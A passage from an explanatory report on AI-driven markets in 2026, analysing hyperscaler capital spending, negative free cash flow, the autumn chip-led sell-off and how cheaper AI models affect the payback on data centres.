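AI spending was only part of the reason for Alphabet's fall. Google Search revenue grew by 12%, below the 15% analysts had expected, and some investors feared that AI was taking users away from it. Investors were now applying the disruption fear to one of the companies building AI. The negative free cash flow also included a $5.2 billion fine from the European Union and the cost of stocking up on Alphabet's own AI chips, which it had started selling to other companies. Without the fine, free cash flow would have been about −$3.9 billion.

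Late deliveries of computing capacity from other companies contributed to Microsoft's positive cash flow. Microsoft had planned to spend about $50 billion in the quarter, but spending an extra $5 billion would still have left it with plenty of cash. Its contracted future revenue had grown by 73% in a year, to $677 billion.

Meta, which relies mainly on advertising for its return, raised its revenue by 26%, but its operating profit fell 37%. Without $9.9 billion of legal costs, operating profit would have risen by about 11%. That is still much less than the rise in revenue, so Meta's other costs were growing faster than its sales.

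Google Cloud's operating margin rose from 30.1% at the end of 2025 to 36.2%, and AWS earned $17.8 billion on revenue of $46 billion. These margins should have been shrinking if a price war had been passing the gains from AI to users. They do not yet include depreciation on equipment that has not entered service, so they will be harder to sustain once that equipment is in use.

Revenue also came fairly close to what the 2025 spending required. In the earlier example, each dollar of capital expenditure had to bring in about 40 cents of revenue a year. At that rate, Amazon's $132 billion of capital expenditure in 2025 would have to bring in about $53 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS's annualized revenue was about $52 billion higher than a year before. The comparison is rough, because Amazon's spending also covers warehouses and much of AWS's growth came from ordinary computing.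 The $220 billion budget for 2026 would have to bring in another $88 billion a year.

### Strong demand and negative cash flow

A company pays for a data centre upfront and earns the money back over several years. If it keeps raising its spending, the cost of new data centres can exceed the income from older ones, even when every one is profitable over its lifetime.

Suppose each $100 of equipment brings in $30 a year after running costs for five years, or $150 in total. That is a return of about 15% a year. Also suppose a company doubles its spending on equipment twice and then holds it steady. The last column shows the company's free cash flow if each $100 of equipment instead brings in only $18 a year, or $90 in total, a loss of $10.

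| Year | Spending | Cash coming in | Free cash flow | Free cash flow if the equipment loses money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | −$100 | −$100 |
| 2 | $200 | $30 | −$170 | −$182 |
| 3 | $400 | $90 | −$310 | −$346 |
| 4 | $400 | $210 | −$190 | −$274 |
| 5 | $400 | $330 | −$70 | −$202 |
| 6 | $400 | $450 | +$50 | −$130 |
| 7 | $400 | $540 | +$140 | −$76 |
| 8 | $400 | $600 | +$200 | −$40 |

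The good investment and the bad one look almost the same for the first three years, and differ clearly only after spending stops growing. The hyperscalers' spending was still growing in October 2026, with quarterly capital expenditure up 84% in a year. Negative cash flow at that stage reflects very fast investment and can't be used to judge whether they were investing well.

A company still has to get through the years of negative cash flow. Wang Xinlin cites an S&P Global Ratings forecast that six hyperscalers, including Oracle and SpaceX, would have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and would not recover until about 2029. They need lenders until then. On Amazon's earnings call, Andy Jassy said, "We can fund this plan".

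Companies that build too much may also find it harder to order less the following year than optimists argued in February. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet as reporting $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had yet to begin. These cover several years and include energy, but they leave Alphabet less free to stop if demand weakens.

### The autumn sell-off

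In February, investors sold the companies paying for data centres while TSMC and Samsung gained. By autumn, many were more worried about the chipmakers.

On the morning of 14 September, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index of chip shares fell almost 6% after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stronger safety measures and slower development of AI models. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose 1% to 2%. Gil Luria of DA Davidson told Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, that if AI progress slows, the hyperscalers can stop building and collect revenue from what they already own, which would increase their cash flow, while Nvidia would lose orders.

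The Nasdaq Composite set a record in October. On 5 November it fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below that record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Two weeks later it lost 10% in a week, its steepest weekly fall since 2020, according to Croucher's *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (2026). The companies in it lost more than $4 trillion. After a rebound and another drop, the index stood at 24,187 on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026), almost the same as a month earlier.

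Chip shares fell most. The Philadelphia chip index lost a quarter of its value in October and November (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). It had been up 87.5% for the year on 6 October, so it was probably still well up for the year after the fall. But Herbert reported that the S&P 500's chip index was slightly down for the year by late November. The gap is probably due to Nvidia, which has a much larger weight in the S&P index.

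Software shares were also slightly down for the year, but by less than chip shares. Holdings records at State Street, a bank that looks after shares for large investors, showed its clients selling chipmakers and buying software companies. A Deutsche Bank strategist told Herbert that investors now saw chipmakers the way they had seen software companies six to nine months earlier.

The change suggests that the payback fear had shifted. In February, investors worried that hyperscalers would keep spending and earn too little. By November, more of them seemed to worry that the spending would stop. A halt would hurt chipmakers far more than the companies paying for the data centres, which would at least save cash.

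### Other explanations for the autumn falls

Interest rates were high, and the US Federal Reserve was still raising them. In the earlier example, raising the discount rate from 9% to 9.5% cuts the price of the $125 share by 11%, to $111. But the ten-year US government bond yield had already touched 5% in mid-September, and the Nasdaq still set a record the following month. High rates also hurt companies whose profits lie far in the future, so software shares should have fallen at least as much as chip shares. Rates probably mattered more by making borrowing more expensive, since three of the four big spenders could no longer cover their capital expenditure from their own cash.

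The midterm elections on 3 November fit the pattern better. The Democrats won control of Congress, and investors expected more political resistance to data centres, which would mean fewer chip sales. The Nasdaq fell 5.5% two days later. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) listed the election result alongside worries about financing and returns. But Alphabet's record fall came five days before the vote.

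Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November amid a personal scandal, and the company's shares fell 23% in the week the Nasdaq lost 10%. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier, so weak sales did not cause the fall. Its shares soared when the board reinstated Huang on 23 November. If Nvidia was worth about $5 trillion before the fall, it accounted for a little over a quarter of the $4 trillion loss. Huang's resignation made the week much worse, but other companies still lost nearly $3 trillion.

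Investors may have sold other technology shares to buy into Anthropic's listing on 19 November. The base offering raised about $81 billion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is about 2% of the week's losses, too little to explain much of the fall. Anthropic's shares also rose 17% on their first day, which is hard to reconcile with investors abandoning AI in general.

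Croucher saw the sell-off as a judgment on how companies were financing AI. The technology analyst Dan Ives called it a "panic driven sell-off" caused by the election, Nvidia and the Federal Reserve, among other things. The European Central Bank's review that month partly supported both views. It found that free cash flow had turned negative at most American hyperscalers, which were borrowing to make up the shortfall, but that their earnings had broadly kept up with expectations. No study has separated these causes. The payback fear clearly contributed, because investors sold Amazon and Alphabet shares over their results before either the election or Nvidia's crisis.

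### How cheaper models feed the payback fear

A cheaper AI model can make data centres less valuable if it needs less computing and leaves equipment idle. It can also do so by taking customers from AI laboratories that have promised to pay for that equipment. Taboga's comparison of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 helps separate these risks.

DeepSeek raised the first fear. Training its base model reportedly cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, while outsiders estimated that training GPT-4 cost about $79 million. Some analysts doubted DeepSeek's figure, but the Philadelphia semiconductor index fell 9.1%.

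Kimi K3 was not nearly as cheap. A standard set of tests cost 29% less to run on it than on GPT-5.6 Sol, but more than three times as much as on GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. The main news was that the leading laboratories had one more competitor. Meta's shares, which had risen 1.9% after DeepSeek's release, fell 5.2% after Kimi K3's, and Alphabet's fell 6.5%, though other news also affected these prices.

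Data centres stayed in use as AI models became cheaper. If the price of using AI falls by 90%, usage has to grow tenfold to keep revenue the same. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends developers' requests to different AI models, weekly use grew about 110-fold, from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. Taboga calls this an example of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it.

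The second risk looks more serious. Closed models from the four leading American laboratories made up 62% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 but only 23% in July. Their use nearly tripled over that period, but use of cheaper models grew much faster. Taboga cites the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. OpenRouter's figures overstate the shift, because its customers can switch models easily. Still, Microsoft is exposed, because OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its contracted future revenue in January. If laboratories lose business to cheaper competitors, they may struggle to honour such contracts even if total demand for computing keeps growing.

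### What ten months can settle

A risk can be real and still do no damage within ten months. Suppose that in February investors thought AI would eventually ruin 30 out of 100 software companies, and that six of those 30 would show clear damage by December. The other 24 would still look healthy, as would the 70 safe companies. Investors should then put the risk for each healthy-looking company at 24 in 94, or about 26%, which is only about four percentage points lower than in February.

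The effect on the share price is also small. A share worth $125 if the company is safe and $40 if AI ruins it should trade at about $99.50 with a 30% risk of ruin and $103 with a 26% risk, a rise of roughly 4%. The software index rose by more than 35% from its April low, which the absence of damage can't fully justify. Investors were too frightened in April, were too confident in October, or had learned something more, for example that AI laboratories were willing to partner with software companies.

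Ten months of results would be more informative if the damage came faster. If 18 of the 30 doomed companies should have been in visible trouble by December, the risk for a company that still looked healthy would drop to 12 in 82, or about 15%. The results are therefore strong evidence against predictions of a sudden collapse, but only weak evidence against predictions of trouble in the 2030s.

Later results also supported only part of the payback fear. Capital expenditure did consume the hyperscalers' cash, as some analysts had warned in February, but demand had not disappointed by the autumn. Whether the spending earns an adequate return depends on what customers pay to use the equipment until about 2031.

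Later share prices are weaker evidence than results, because they are forecasts too. Intuit's 58% fall shows that investors still expected AI to damage its business, and they could be as wrong about Intuit as they were about CrowdStrike in February.
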